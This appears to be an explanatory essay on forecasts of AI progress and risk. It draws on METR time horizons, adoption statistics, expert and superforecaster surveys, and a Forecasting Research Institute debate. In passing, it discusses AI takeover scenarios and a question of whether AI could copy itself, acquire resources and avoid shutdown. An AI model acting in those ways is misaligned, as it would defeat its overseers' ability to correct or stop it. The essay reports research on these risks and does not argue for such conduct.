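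Progress is less impressive on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train a model on millions of programs because software can check each one automatically, but nobody can check a research idea that way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the acceleration may not be general. Robot tasks fall between programming and research in how easily they can be checked. Software can often use a camera to check whether a robot has made a bed, but each attempt takes minutes, long enough for a computer to check thousands of programs.

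Adoption looks very different from time horizons. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that in the third quarter, 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily.

Models have improved tenfold in a year on one measure, while most businesses haven't started to use them. Narayanan, Kapoor and those who agree with them think their theory predicts this gap between capability and adoption. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

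*AI 2027* forecasts an explosion in AI ability that is compatible with all the adoption figures, because its scenario doesn't depend on ordinary businesses. The company that builds an AI is also its first user, and can apply it to AI research the same day. METR's report on Anthropic is evidence of this kind of adoption, which a survey of restaurants and plumbers would miss.

Slow adoption is a strong reason to expect gradual job losses, but a much weaker reason to rule out a takeover or a biological attack, because either could start with a single user. But an AI would still need capable robots before it could do without people. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that people lack clear frameworks for thinking about what happens when AI systems build better successors. If he is right, forecasters can't settle their disagreement by extending either trend line.

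### What surveys of experts found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in late 2023. The 2,778 respondents had all published in leading AI conferences or journals. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". More than two-thirds thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones.

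The wording made a large difference. Grace and colleagues asked another group how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control AI. The median answer rose to 10 per cent, even though a disaster from this one cause can't be more likely than a disaster from all AI-related causes combined. A third version limited the disaster to the next 100 years, and the median was 5 per cent again. These answers show that many researchers take the risk seriously, but they are poor evidence of whether the probability is 5 or 10 per cent.

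The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023, gave participants months to think and argue. They were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3 per cent chance of AI causing extinction. The median superforecaster gave about 2 per cent and 0.4 per cent. For 2030, the median in both groups was well under 1 per cent.

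Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Anyone whose low estimate of extinction risk depended on slow progress has a reason to reconsider it, though this doesn't prove that the estimates were too low.

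The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In its first results, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as electricity or cars did. That sounds like severe disruption, although experts disagreed widely about the speed.

Each wave of the panel covers different questions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 of the experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public about AI in science and medicine. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a wave about the possibility that AI-driven research will lead to an explosion of AI abilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked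 panelists about METR's time horizons and, for the first time, repeated a question from the first wave. Repeating questions lets the institute see how experts revise their forecasts as evidence arrives.

### Anthropic's staff and everyone else

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees of the AI company Anthropic in August 2026. Thirty-nine per cent of the adults and 91 per cent of the employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their present work by then, compared with 5 per cent of US workers.

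In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the groups seem to disagree more about how capable AI will be than about how the economy would respond to it.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that when researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median adult's answers implied growth of 5.4 per cent in US output in 2030, and the median Anthropic employee's implied 17.1 per cent. Beliefs about how much time AI saves accounted for the largest part of the difference. Anthropic's staff see new models before anyone else, but they also do the kind of work AI is best at and have a financial interest in its success. A nurse's lower estimate of time saved may be just as accurate for a hospital.

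Few of these surveys say much about robots:

| Survey | Period covered | Questions about robots |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | No fixed date for most questions | Folding laundry and wiring a house, among others |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Risks up to 2030, 2050 and 2100 | None in the questions about AI risk |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since 2025 | Mostly up to 2030 or 2040 | Driverless taxis by 2030 |
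| Anthropic, August 2026 | 2027 and 2030 | Little or nothing; the economic model covers knowledge work |

None of these forecasts estimates how likely general-purpose robots are to cause a catastrophe in the next ten years, so people who quote them for or against the moderate claim are using answers to different questions.

Polls of the public have a similar problem, because people who give the same answer may be thinking of next year or of the next thousand years. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Among those who had used chatbots, 85 per cent found them at least somewhat helpful.

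### A debate that changed few minds

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

The median worried participant initially gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a similarly severe collapse. By the end this had fallen to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Both groups came to understand each other's reasons, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap.

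The sceptics and the worried group made fairly similar forecasts for events before 2030, and disagreed mainly about what would happen between then and 2100. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer together. When Rosenberg and colleagues included severe harms short of extinction, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40. Many sceptics therefore disagreed because they thought the world changes slowly, not because they thought AI would always be safe.

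The groups also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring them closer together. The best one they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the groups, which is more than 20 percentage points, by only about one point.

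Years without a catastrophe won't settle it either. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1 per cent over ten years and another puts it at 20 per cent, spread evenly over the period. After five quiet years, the first had expected that outcome with probability 0.995 and the second with probability 0.894. Someone who started out thinking each equally likely to be right should now favour the first with a probability of

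0.995 ÷ (0.995 + 0.894) ≈ 0.53.

Five years of safety would have moved them from 50 per cent to 53.

The debate took place before AI agents could work for a day at a time, and some forecasters now see the danger as much closer. In September 2026 a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). According to SmarterArticles, he meant within ten years. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, though it also has a section on the many sceptics. Disagreement about the near term is therefore wider now than it was among the 22 participants in 2023.

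### If disruption is the likeliest outcome

Someone who gives catastrophe a 5 per cent chance in the next ten years should still forecast disruption. Many people on both sides could agree that disruption is more likely than catastrophe. They disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is large enough to change what anyone should do.

It doesn't have to be large. With 8 billion people alive, even the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 gives

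0.0038 × 8,000,000,000 ≈ 30 million

expected deaths, before counting anyone born later. A government that accepted that figure could justify spending a great deal to reduce it, while still planning mainly for unemployment and retraining.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no agreed theory to calculate from. The reversal in Grace and colleagues' survey supports their argument. A government that banned AI research because of a 5 per cent estimate would give up medicines and wealth because of a risk that might have been 0.1 per cent. But the same unreliability makes it hard to defend a probability of zero, and *AI 2027* was wrong about the timing of AI progress by several years in each direction within about twelve months.

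Some precautions are worthwhile under either forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from failures it can't predict. For example, human repair crews at a power company would help after a storm or an attack by a hostile AI. Pausing AI development is a much harder choice, because it would sacrifice a lot if the moderate forecast is right and bring enormous benefits if Christiano is right. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, though a researcher could favour this and still think catastrophe unlikely.
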